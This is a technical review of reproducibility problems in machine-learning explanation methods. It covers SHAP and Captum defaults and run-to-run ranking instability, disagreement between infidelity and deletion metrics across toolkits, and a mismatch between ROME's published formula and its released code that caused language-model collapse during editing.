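Even within the interventional version, the attributions depend on the background data. Suppose a model's output is a person's age. For a 30-year-old, the attribution to age is −10 if the average age in the background data is 40, but +30 if a zero replaces the missing age.

SHAP's KernelSHAP requires the user to supply background data, whereas Captum's *KernelShap* replaces missing features with zero unless the user specifies something else. The R package kernelshap, as described in *Kernel SHAP*, draws the background data by default from the rows the user wants explained. The three also evaluate the model on very different numbers of feature subsets by default.

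| Library | Default replacement for missing features | Default number of subsets |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | None; the user must supply background data | 2,048 plus twice the number of features |
| Captum | Zero | 25 |
| kernelshap | 200 random rows, if the user supplies enough | All, for up to eight features; otherwise it samples until the estimates are precise enough or it reaches an iteration limit |

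Captum's page describes the default as 50, but the function signature on the same page sets it to 25, which is the value used. Xplique's *Kernel Shap* page lists a default of 800.

Ten features have 1,024 subsets. SHAP's default is enough to cover all of them, while Captum's covers at most 2.4%. With more than 25 features, Captum's default gives the regression fewer samples than coefficients, so an ordinary regression has no unique solution. Captum's developers recommend grouping the features into a small number of units, and their sample code uses 200 samples for 16 features. They evidently don't expect users to rely on the default, although users aren't required to change it.

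Another SHAP default removes features from the explanation. Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has kept ten features and set the attributions of the rest to zero. Older versions used a different rule, so upgrading the library can change the attributions. The R package kernelshap also changed its defaults in version 0.7.0, released in August 2024, which made background data optional.

### How far SHAP rankings change between runs

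When a program samples at random, two runs with the same settings can give different results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. Holding each model and input fixed, they drew 100 random rows of background data and calculated the SHAP values, and repeated this with five different seeds.

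These are the results for KernelSHAP on the FT-Transformer, which had the most disagreement about the top three features:

| Dataset | Two runs disagree on the top feature | Two runs disagree on the set of top three | Five runs don't all agree on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 28% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 30% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 49% | 67.7% |

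For ACS Income, two runs disagreed on the set of top three features 24% of the time.

On Give Me Some Credit, a borrower who asked for the main reason behind the model's output would often get a different answer on a second run. The cause must be the choice of background rows, because Hwang and colleagues allowed 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every combination of ten features. Increasing the background data from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement on the top three features from 49% to 19%. SHAP's `Independent` masker, its standard tool for tabular background data, keeps at most 100 rows by default, so a user who supplies 1,600 may not get the benefit.

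The attribution values hardly changed. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of SHAP values, it almost never exceeded what they would expect from a random model of attributions. Their explanation, which seems right, is that many features have similar scores, so a tiny change can swap their ranks. Two runs can therefore produce very similar values but rank the features differently, and most readers look at the ranking.

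Their most striking example is a German Credit applicant whose feature rankings varied unusually widely. The model gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Two of the five runs had no top-three feature in common, and the amount of credit requested ranked anywhere from first to sixth. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

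Summarizing the background data into clusters, which SHAP's developers suggest for larger problems, makes the results much more stable, but they can differ consistently from those the full dataset would give. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation 89% of the time with clusters, compared with 6% with random rows. Clustering changes the background, and so changes the quantity being calculated. A researcher who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would wrongly prefer clusters here.

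Setting a seed doesn't always help. SHAP's page for KernelSHAP lists a seed "for reproducibility", but Hwang and colleagues report that it doesn't affect which subsets KernelSHAP samples. Even a working seed only makes a random draw repeatable, not more representative. SHAP's permutation estimator, which adds features one by one in random orders, sets no seed by default. This makes no difference for models in which features interact only in pairs, because one pass through the features and back gives the exact answer.

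The R package returns standard errors, which is better because users can see whether a gap between two features is larger than the sampling error. These standard errors only measure error from sampling subsets for a given background, so a different background could still change the ranking.

The disagreement gets worse with many features. Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, keeping only ten in each explanation, as SHAP now does by default. Two runs typically shared about five of their ten features, and their top three differed around 80% of the time.

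### When the model is retrained

Some researchers publish their code but not their trained model, so anyone repeating the study has to train a new one. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested how this retraining affects attributions. They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 with nine different seeds to recognize speakers, their gender, or the intent of a spoken command. The nine versions were at least 99% accurate on each task and gave nearly identical answers. They then ran four of Captum's attribution methods and measured how much each pair of models overlapped in the 20% of the input with the highest attribution scores.

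Two random lists would overlap by 20%. IG was generally the most reliable method, but its overlap was below 50% for most tasks. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one input, was barely better than chance in most cases. Adding up the scores over whole words didn't help much. Removing whole words and recording the change in output worked far better, but only for recognizing commands, where a few specific words determine the answer.

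Shen and colleagues treat the low overlap as a failure of the attribution methods because they assume that models with such similar behavior rely on similar features. But models can behave identically while relying on different features. When one feature copies the other, $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ give the same outputs, and attributions of (2, 0) and (0, 2) describe them correctly. Speech contains many redundant cues to a speaker's identity, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between the nine models. Either way, the result suggests that a published heatmap may be hard to reproduce.

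Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background data on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones.

### How large is a large gap?

Different attribution methods often disagree, and the size of that disagreement gives a baseline for judging gaps between libraries. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement. Nearly all said that raw values from different methods aren't directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. The researchers called a disagreement non-trivial if fewer than 75% of features matched or if the rank correlation was below 0.5.

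They then compared six methods on four datasets. The table shows some of their results alongside those from the ECG test by Peter and colleagues, which ran IG in two libraries.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP, regions of images | 0.90 |
| LIME and the other five methods, news text | 0.27 on average |
| KernelSHAP and the other five methods, news text | 0.11 on average |
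| IG and SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input), image pixels | 0.001 |
| IG and IG from two libraries, ECGs | −0.14 on average |

By this measure, the gap between the two libraries is very large, because their versions of the same method agreed less than the pairs of different methods in the table. An ECG has thousands of points, so the fairest comparison is with image pixels. Correlations there also tend to be low, but the libraries' correlation of −0.14 is still below the 0.001 for image pixels.

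SHAP varies less from run to run. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs had the same top feature 57% of the time, below the 75% threshold. But when their top three features differed, often only one of the three may have changed, and the average overlap could have been as high as 84%. Whether this disagreement is trivial depends on whether the reader needs the main reason or just a short list of important features.

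Krishna and colleagues also found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and IG agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from one pair consistently disagreed with methods from the other. Koenen and Wright's explanation is that the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributed. If Zennit's IG does leave out the final multiplication, its results belong with the sensitivity methods, and we'd expect a large disagreement with Captum.

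Krishna and colleagues' thresholds are too lenient for comparing two libraries that run the same method with the same settings. The libraries' results should match up to numerical error, as they did for the other four methods that Peter and colleagues tested. A rank correlation of 0.9 would easily count as agreement between different methods, but between two implementations of IG it would still need an explanation.

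## Do different toolkits give the same explanation the same score?

Different toolkits can give the same attributions very different infidelity scores. In one test, the lowest and highest scores for a single set of attributions differed by a factor of about 20,000. The attribution methods ranked in the same order in every toolkit, but later work on other metrics shows that changing one setting can change even the ranking.

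### One digit, four implementations

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict, $I^{\top}\phi$, and the actual change, $f(x)-f(x-I)$, so a perfect score is zero. The formula doesn't specify which perturbations $I$ to use.

In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), Le, Nauta and colleagues tested infidelity because it had more implementations than any other metric in the 17 toolkits they surveyed. They used three methods in Quantus to explain a network's classification of one image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The methods were IG, Saliency (the gradient at the input) and GradientShap, a relative of IG that averages over random baselines. They then scored the attributions with the original code from infidelity's inventors and with three toolkits, all on default settings.

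| Implementation | IG | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency's score divided by IG's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |

The same IG attributions received infidelity scores of 2.36 and 5,735. If two papers each reported one of these scores, a reader would naturally think that the paper reporting 2.36 had a far better explanation.

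All four implementations rank IG first and Saliency last, but the size of the gaps between methods varies. Saliency is about 5% worse than GradientShap in Captum and about 200 times worse in Quantus. A researcher using Quantus would probably call Saliency useless for this image, while one using Captum might see little reason to avoid it.

One image is enough to show that the values aren't comparable, since that takes only one counterexample, but it's much weaker evidence that the ranking is stable. IG and GradientShap are similar methods with similar scores, and all four implementations would agree on their order one time in eight even if each ordered them at random. In Quantus, their scores are only 3.5% apart, and Quantus by default estimates infidelity from ten perturbations, so a second run might have reversed the order.

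### Why the infidelity scores differ

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default perturbations, which differ a lot. Quantus blacks out patches four pixels wide. InterpretDL enlarges the image to 224 pixels and covers it with grey squares of 32, 64 and 128 pixels, moving each square eight pixels at a time. That makes 1,235 perturbations for a square image. The original code moves its squares one pixel at a time, but InterpretDL's developers chose the larger step to save computation.

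Captum has no default perturbation. Users have to write their own function, so we can't tell from "default settings" which perturbation Le and colleagues used. The example in Captum's documentation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Noise that small could produce a score of 5,735 only if the attributions were implausibly large, so Le and colleagues probably used something else.

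In the earlier example, $f(a,b)=3a+b$, IG's score depends on the size of the perturbation. At the input (−1, 2) with a zero baseline, IG's attributions were (−3, 2) and the plain gradient was (3, 1). Suppose the evaluator subtracts 1 from each feature in turn. For $a$, IG's attribution predicts a drop of −3 in the output, but the actual drop is 3, so the squared error is 36. For $b$, it predicts a drop of 2 and the actual drop is 1, so the squared error is 1. The mean is 18.5. If the evaluator subtracts 2 instead, both errors double before squaring, and the mean rises to 74. The gradient scores 0 both times because it predicts every drop exactly.

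IG's attributions are correct here, but the evaluator treats them as rates of change per unit, when they are contributions measured over the whole distance from the baseline to the input. Captum has a setting that corrects this by dividing each perturbation by the feature's distance from the baseline. Subtracting 1 from $a$ then counts as −1 times that distance, so IG's prediction becomes (−1) × (−3) = 3, which is correct. With this setting, IG scores 0 and the gradient scores badly.

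InterpretDL and the original code also apply a correction that isn't in the published formula. They multiply the predicted changes by a number $\beta$, chosen to make the error as small as possible:

$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[I^{\top}\phi\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I^{\top}\phi)^2\big]}$$

This removes the effect of the attributions' scale, so multiplying every attribution by 1,000 no longer changes the score. Captum offers the same correction, but it is off by default, and the Quantus documentation doesn't list it. The table shows how each choice affects the example's score.

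| How the evaluator calculates infidelity | IG (−3, 2) | Gradient (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations of 1 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Perturbations of 2 | 74 | 0 |
| Perturbations of 1, scaled by $\beta$ | 3.12 | 0 |
| Perturbations of 1, divided by distance from baseline | 0 | 18.1 |

The last row reverses the ranking. No one has changed the model, the input or the attributions.

Le and colleagues don't mention the $\beta$ correction, but it may explain more of the gap in their results than the perturbations do. The two implementations that apply it gave IG scores of 1.21 and 2.36, while the two that don't by default gave scores in the thousands. With the correction, infidelity can't exceed the mean squared change in the model's output, since $\beta$ could always be set to zero. Without it, infidelity has no upper limit. Saliency's score of 5,356,752 in Quantus corresponds to a typical error of about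 2,300 units of output. Blacking out a small patch is very unlikely to change a digit classifier's output that much, so nearly all of the error must come from the size of the attributions. Rerunning the Captum test with its `normalize` option on would show how much of the gap disappears.

Because $\beta$ can be negative, the correction also gives a perfect score of 0 to attributions of (−3, −1), which get the direction of every effect wrong. Without the correction, they score 20. Researchers who care about signs should therefore be wary of the corrected version, even though its scores are easier to compare.

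The difference between contributions and rates could also be part of why Saliency came last. IG and GradientShap return contributions, while Saliency returns rates, and according to Captum's documentation, users should change the setting accordingly. Le and colleagues don't report doing so. InterpretDL represents each perturbation as a mask of zeros and ones, which suits contributions but not rates. Saliency may well have been the worst explanation of this digit, but we can't tell from this test whether it came last for that reason or because of its units.

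Other libraries also differ. attribench applies $\beta$, while BEExAI, a library for tabular data, perturbs the input with random noise whose size is a parameter.

### A metric that two toolkits agreed on

Peter and colleagues, whose ECG test found that two libraries' IG rankings were almost unrelated, also looked for metrics they could compare across time-series toolkits. They found separate implementations of only one, ROC-AUC, in Quantus and time_interpret, and these gave consistent values.

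ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important feature has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so computing it requires knowing in advance which features are truly important. Suppose four features have attributions of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first and third are the important ones. Pairing each important feature with each unimportant one gives four pairs. The important feature has the higher attribution in three of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

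This calculation doesn't run the model, so it needs no perturbation, baseline or number of samples. It uses only the order of the attributions, so their scale doesn't matter. Two implementations could still differ in how they treat ties or whether they take absolute values first, but in little else. By contrast, the documentation for time_interpret's package, tint, lists a baseline and a number of samples among the settings for comprehensiveness, a metric that removes important features and measures how far the output falls.

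The drawback is that ROC-AUC compares an explanation with the known answer, not with the model. Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues describe the problem in *OpenXAI* (2022). Suppose only features A and B determine the true labels, but C and D are correlated with them, and a model learns to use C and D. An explanation that correctly points to C and D will then get a poor score. They designed synthetic data with independent features to avoid this. For most real data, nobody knows the right answer.

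One metric in two toolkits is also a very small sample, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge. Their toolkits contain 52 metrics between them, but the third toolkit with metrics, XTSC-Bench, takes all of its metrics from Quantus, so agreement between those two would show nothing. New libraries also tend to add new metrics instead of reimplementing old ones, which leaves researchers with no second implementation to check the new ones against. When OpenXAI came out, 18 of its 22 metrics were in no earlier library, according to its developers.

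### Deletion tests and their fill-ins

Using one toolkit avoids differences in code, and Le and colleagues still consider comparisons within a single toolkit valuable. But settings can change the ranking even within one toolkit, and the best evidence of this comes from deletion tests.

A deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the model's output. If the attributions are good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. In both tests, the evaluator has to fill in missing pixels with something. This fill-in plays the same role as the baseline in IG, but it is part of the metric rather than the attribution method.

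Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the deletion test with 11 fill-ins, including black, the mean color, random noise, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of their frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill-in, and they saw the same instability with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. They ran everything in Xplique with default settings for the attribution methods, so differences between toolkits can't be the cause.

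They also show that the problem exists for linear models, where they can work out the best attributions exactly. IG, gradient times input, Occlusion and RISE (which averages over random masks) are the best methods with a zero fill-in, while Saliency and SmoothGrad are the best with uniform noise added to the pixels.

The earlier example $3a+b$ shows why. At the new input (0.5, 2), the output is 3.5. IG with a zero baseline gives (1.5, 2), so $b$ is removed first, while the gradient is (3, 1), so $a$ is removed first. The next table compares removing a feature by setting it to zero with removing it by subtracting 0.5, a fixed stand-in for noise.

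| Feature removed first | Method that chooses it | Output if the feature becomes zero | Output if the feature falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Gradient | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $b$ | IG | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Integrated gradients (IG) produces the larger fall in output when features are set to zero, and the plain gradient produces the larger fall when they are shifted. Setting a feature to zero tests how much it contributed, while shifting it tests how sensitive the output is to it. The evaluator's choice of replacement value therefore partly determines which family of methods scores better.

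In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) compared methods including IG and Saliency on about 50 tabular datasets, using zero as the fill-in value throughout. They chose zero because it tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero, and left the effect of this choice to further research. If Picard and colleagues' linear result carries over to these models, the benchmark favors IG over Saliency from the start.

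Insertion rankings were much more stable in Picard and colleagues' tests, but a stable ranking is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill-in, which is unlike anything the network saw in training. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from such unfamiliar images. Picard and colleagues think the score mostly reflects how quickly a method makes the image look normal again.

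None of the 11 fill-ins both removed the information in the pixels and kept the image familiar to the network. A generative model that paints in realistic content doesn't solve the problem. If a network recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, and the evidence will still be there. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image for each network that makes the activations feeding its last layer zero. This gave a better compromise, but because each network has its own fill-in, a deletion score for one network would be even harder to compare with a score for another.

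In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy* (2024), Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of six methods varied with the fill-in, and they proposed a score called SRG to make the rankings consistent. Picard and colleagues tested SRG with more methods and fill-ins and found that it didn't fully remove the variation.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified another problem: the shape of the removed area can reveal the image's class. If an attribution method picks out every pixel of a handwritten 7 and the evaluator blanks them out, the hole still looks like a 7. This is especially damaging in Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test that removes the important pixels and trains a new network on the altered images, because the new network can learn to classify images by the shapes of the holes. The paper's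 alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise, which makes the hole hard to see. ROAD requires no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, because the fill-in relies on neighboring pixels being similar.

ROAD seems to make the order of removal matter less. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) used it to compare nine methods on satellite images of burn scars, and ranked them identically whether it removed the most or the least relevant features first. But in one of the two removal orders, five of the nine methods scored within 0.009 of each other, with a reported variability of about 0.01 each, so the match among those five may be partly luck. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses the Quantus version of ROAD, reports only the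 results of removing the most relevant features first, on the grounds that both orders give the same results.

But ROAD scores still depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring attribution maps before scoring them improved the ROAD score in most comparisons. Blurring can't add any information about the model, so it shouldn't improve an explanation. Two researchers who use the same attribution method and metric could therefore get different scores if only one of them smooths the heatmap.

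A more cautious approach is to report results under several settings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, using two fill-ins. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranks methods by their results across many settings.

### How often the best method changes with the metric

Results differ more between metrics than between settings of the same metric. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another.

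Faithfulness metrics can disagree even when each works as intended. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two metrics. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the selected features are kept.

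For example, suppose a model's output is $0.6\max(a,b)+0.4c$ and all three features equal 1, so the output is 1. One explanation ranks $a$ as the most important feature and another ranks $c$ first. Sufficiency scores the first explanation higher, because keeping only $a$ preserves 0.6 of the output and keeping only $c$ preserves 0.4. Comprehensiveness scores the second higher, because removing $c$ lowers the output by 0.4, while removing $a$ changes nothing when $b$ is still 1. Both rankings are correct, because sufficiency measures how much of the output a feature supports by itself and comprehensiveness measures how much the output depends on that feature.

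Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement, and that researchers must decide what an explanation is meant to show before choosing how to score it. That seems correct, and it means users can't rely on a toolkit to pick the right metric. It also means that disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores isn't a sign of a bug, whereas disagreement between two implementations of infidelity with the same settings is.

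Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, report enough results to count how often the winner changes. They studied uncertainty attributions, which explain why a model is unsure instead of why it made a prediction, so the counts may not carry over to ordinary attributions. They combined several attribution methods with two ways of estimating uncertainty and scored the results with eight metrics. These are the winning attribution methods for six of them (the other two are variants of repeatability and of similarity to a theoretical estimate):

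| Metric | Winner on wine-quality data | Winner on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness of the attributions | Gradient × input | LRP |
| Repeatability | IG | LRP |
| Deletion test | IG | GradientSHAP |
| Stability under small input changes | SHAP | Four-way tie |
| Response to a deliberately distorted feature | IG and gradient × input | GradientSHAP |
| Similarity to a theoretical estimate | IG | Gradient × input |

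On the wine data, IG came first or tied for first on six of the eight metrics, but on MNIST it didn't win outright on any of the six in the table. The two comparisons also included different methods, since GradientSHAP ran only on MNIST, and SHAP and LIME ran only on the wine data. Some of the margins were tiny, which a benchmark that reported only the winner would hide. In the last row, for instance, IG won with a score of 0.994, against 0.993 for gradient × input.

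Schiller and colleagues also used a rank correlation to check whether each metric ranks the methods the same way from one input to the next. On the wine data, the correlation was 0.86 for one version of the similarity metric but only 0.14 for stability under small input changes. When the correlation is that low, a ranking based on one input barely predicts the ranking for the next, which is another reason not to rely on the consistent order that Le and colleagues found for a single digit. The metrics in the last two rows, which Schiller and colleagues designed to measure the same property, were almost uncorrelated.

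Researchers can also adjust a metric to suit their data. *VARSHAP* (2025) took its metric settings from the original publications and an existing benchmark, then fine-tuned them "to ensure an appropriate distribution of scores". This is understandable, because a metric can't compare methods if it gives them all the same score. But the tuned settings depend on that study's models and data, so another team using the same metrics with the original settings could rank the methods differently.

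## Did a coding discrepancy in ROME produce a false finding about model editing?

The discrepancy produced a partly false finding. In early 2024, three research groups found that a single ROME edit could wreck a language model, and one of them called this a fundamental limitation of the method. The cause was a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its released code. But models still deteriorate under thousands of edits after the correction, so the mismatch doesn't explain the broader worry about editing.

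### Reports of sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited two open language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They applied up to 1,000 edits in sequence to each model, using CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for testing editing methods. At first, each model slowly forgot earlier edits. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made it forget almost everything, fail at ordinary language tasks and become hard to edit further.

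Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits". The same edits also disabled a fresh model, moving the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, so the long sequence wasn't the cause. They concluded that the problem was fundamental to ROME. They found no such edits for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and conjectured that changing only one layer made ROME less stable.

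Yang, Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024). They applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of three models and calculated perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and a score above 1,000 counted as collapse. ROME collapsed GPT-2-XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21. For GPT-J, that's about one edit in 258, which fits the earlier finding that sequences broke down after 100 to 1,000 edits.

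The usual editing scores can miss a collapse. One edit, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 6,275 but still got a perfect locality score. Averages also hide the problem because so few edits cause it.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, saw the same sudden jumps in the weights and attributed them to the choice of layer. ROME always edits layer 17 in GPT2-XL and layer 5 in GPT-J, but they argued that some facts are stored in other layers. Their method, WilKE, picks a layer for each fact.

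At least two of these reports relied on the same code. Gupta's group ran the code from ROME's developers, and Yang's group ran EasyEdit, which reuses it. Their agreement was good evidence that the code breaks models, but it couldn't show that the published method does.

### The formula and the code

ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices as a lookup table. The input is a key, a vector that represents the subject of the prompt, and the output is a value, a vector that leads the model to its answer. To edit a fact, ROME finds a value $v$ that produces the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the subject's key returns $v$.

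A subject's key depends on the text before it. To make the edit work in different contexts, ROME puts $N$ short random texts $x_i$ in front of the prompt $p$ and averages the resulting keys:

$$\bar{k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k(x_i\oplus p)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The published method then adds this update to the original matrix $W_0$:

$$\Delta=(v-W_0\bar{k})\,\frac{\bar{k}^{\top}C^{-1}}{\bar{k}^{\top}C^{-1}\bar{k}}$$

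The term $v-W_0\bar{k}$ is the difference between the target value and the value the matrix currently returns for $\bar{k}$. $C$ is the (uncentered) covariance matrix of keys from ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys use. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly $v$ for $\bar{k}$.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a reason in the mathematics why some updates were so large and found none. They then checked the code, which calculates something slightly different:

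$$\Delta_{\text{code}}=(v-W_0k^{o})\,\frac{\bar{k}^{\top}C^{-1}}{\bar{k}^{\top}C^{-1}k^{o}}$$

Here $k^{o}=k(p)$ is the key for the plain prompt, with no random text in front. The code uses the plain key in two places where the published formula uses the averaged one.

EasyEdit's copy of the code has the same mismatch. One file, *compute u*, averages the key over the prefixed prompts. Another, *compute v*, gets a new key from the plain prompt and uses it for both the gap and the denominator. *Compute v* also prints the denominator during every edit as "Division Factor", so a user who knew what to look for could have predicted a collapse.

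A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, let $W_0$ be all zeros, and let the target value be 1. Suppose the averaged key is (1, 0) and the plain key is (0.01, 1). The code's denominator is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01, so the update is (1, 0) / 0.01 = (100, 0). The published formula divides by 1 instead, which gives (1, 0).

| Keys in the formula | Update | Size | Output for the averaged key | Output for the plain key |
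|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (released code) | (100, 0) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Averaged throughout (published formula) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Plain throughout | (0.01, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The mixed formula always returns the right value for the plain key, however large the update. This probably helped the error go unnoticed, because researchers usually test an edit with the plain prompt. The damage appears with other keys, such as the averaged key, which now returns 100.

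For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the mismatch hardly matters. For example, if the plain key were (0.9, 0.1), the code's update would be (1.11, 0). But the code's denominator gets close to zero when the keys are nearly perpendicular after the adjustment by $C^{-1}$. The published formula can't fail in this way, because it uses the averaged key in both places in the denominator.

### What changed when the keys matched

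Gupta and colleagues tested two consistent versions of ROME: r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout, as in the published formula, and p-ROME, which uses the plain key throughout. They made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately and then in sequence. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, so a model choosing at random would score about 50. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

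| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate edits** | | | | |
| Released code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| **Sequential edits** | | | | |
| Released code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

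The sequential results matter most. The released code left GPT-J not much better than chance, while both consistent versions, including p-ROME, kept nearly all their edits and showed no sudden collapse. Either key therefore works, as long as the code uses the same one throughout.

The improvement on separate edits is harder to interpret. At the rate Yang's group found, only about 19 of the 5,000 edits would have caused collapse. Even if all 19 had gone from complete failure to complete success, each average would have risen by only 0.4 points, but locality rose by 4.8. Most of that gain must therefore come from ordinary edits, and it didn't carry over to GPT2-XL, where the overall score slipped from 89.35 to 89.18 with r-ROME. (The released code's locality is exactly 75.8 on both models. That may be a coincidence, but if one figure is a copying error, the gain on GPT-J could be smaller than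 it looks.)

### Why only certain prompts cause collapse

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found the same discrepancy independently. Their paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, compared the edits that had caused collapse with 1,000 others. On GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the collapse cases and 12.78 for the others. The numerators differed by less than a factor of two.

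They then used the averaged key throughout and called this version C-ROME, which performs the same calculation as r-ROME. The table gives the highest perplexity they report for each group of edits.

| Model state | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
| Released code, collapse cases | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Released code, other edits | 74.32 | 50.77 | 36.68 |
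| C-ROME, collapse cases | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |
| C-ROME, other edits | 70.28 | 50.57 | 33.55 |

(The paper's appendix gives a much higher maximum for GPT-2-XL's collapse cases, about 179,000. The conclusion is the same with either figure.)

On GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft, created by" or "Canada is a part of the". These models process text from left to right, so the first token can't use information from any other token, and its key is very different from those of later tokens. Adding random text before the prompt moves the subject out of first place and gives it an ordinary key. The plain key and the averaged key therefore differ greatly for these prompts.

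Newer models mostly avoid the problem by accident, because Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b add a special marker to the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed as well. Even with the marker, Llama2-7b collapsed in 21 cases, which involve subjects that end in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." The researchers don't know why these cases fail, but C-ROME prevents these collapses too.

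This also suggests a different explanation for what Hu's group saw. Before layer 8 of GPT-2-XL, the keys of first tokens are about as spread out as other keys, but they then rapidly bunch together. Editing an earlier layer would therefore keep the plain and averaged keys more alike and could avoid the tiny denominator. Hu and colleagues may well have been right that another layer was safer for these edits, but that doesn't show the facts were stored there. Before the correction came out, they reported that WilKE improved on existing methods by an average of 46.2% on GPT-2-XL and 67.8% on GPT-J. Some of that advantage may have come from avoiding the bug.

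The conjecture about MEMIT also looks weaker now. r-ROME changes only one layer, as the released code does, and it has no disabling edits.

### What the consistent version still fails to do

C-ROME keeps the model intact in the collapse cases, but it usually fails to make the edit. This is expected from the two-dimensional example, where using the averaged key throughout makes the plain key return 0.01 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues avoided this failure by adding one of the random prefixes to the prompt when they tested the edited model.

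| Model | Reliability, plain prompt | Reliability, prefixed prompt | Generalization, prefixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 5.19% | 100% | 16.88% |
| GPT-J | 30.59% | 100% | 32.94% |
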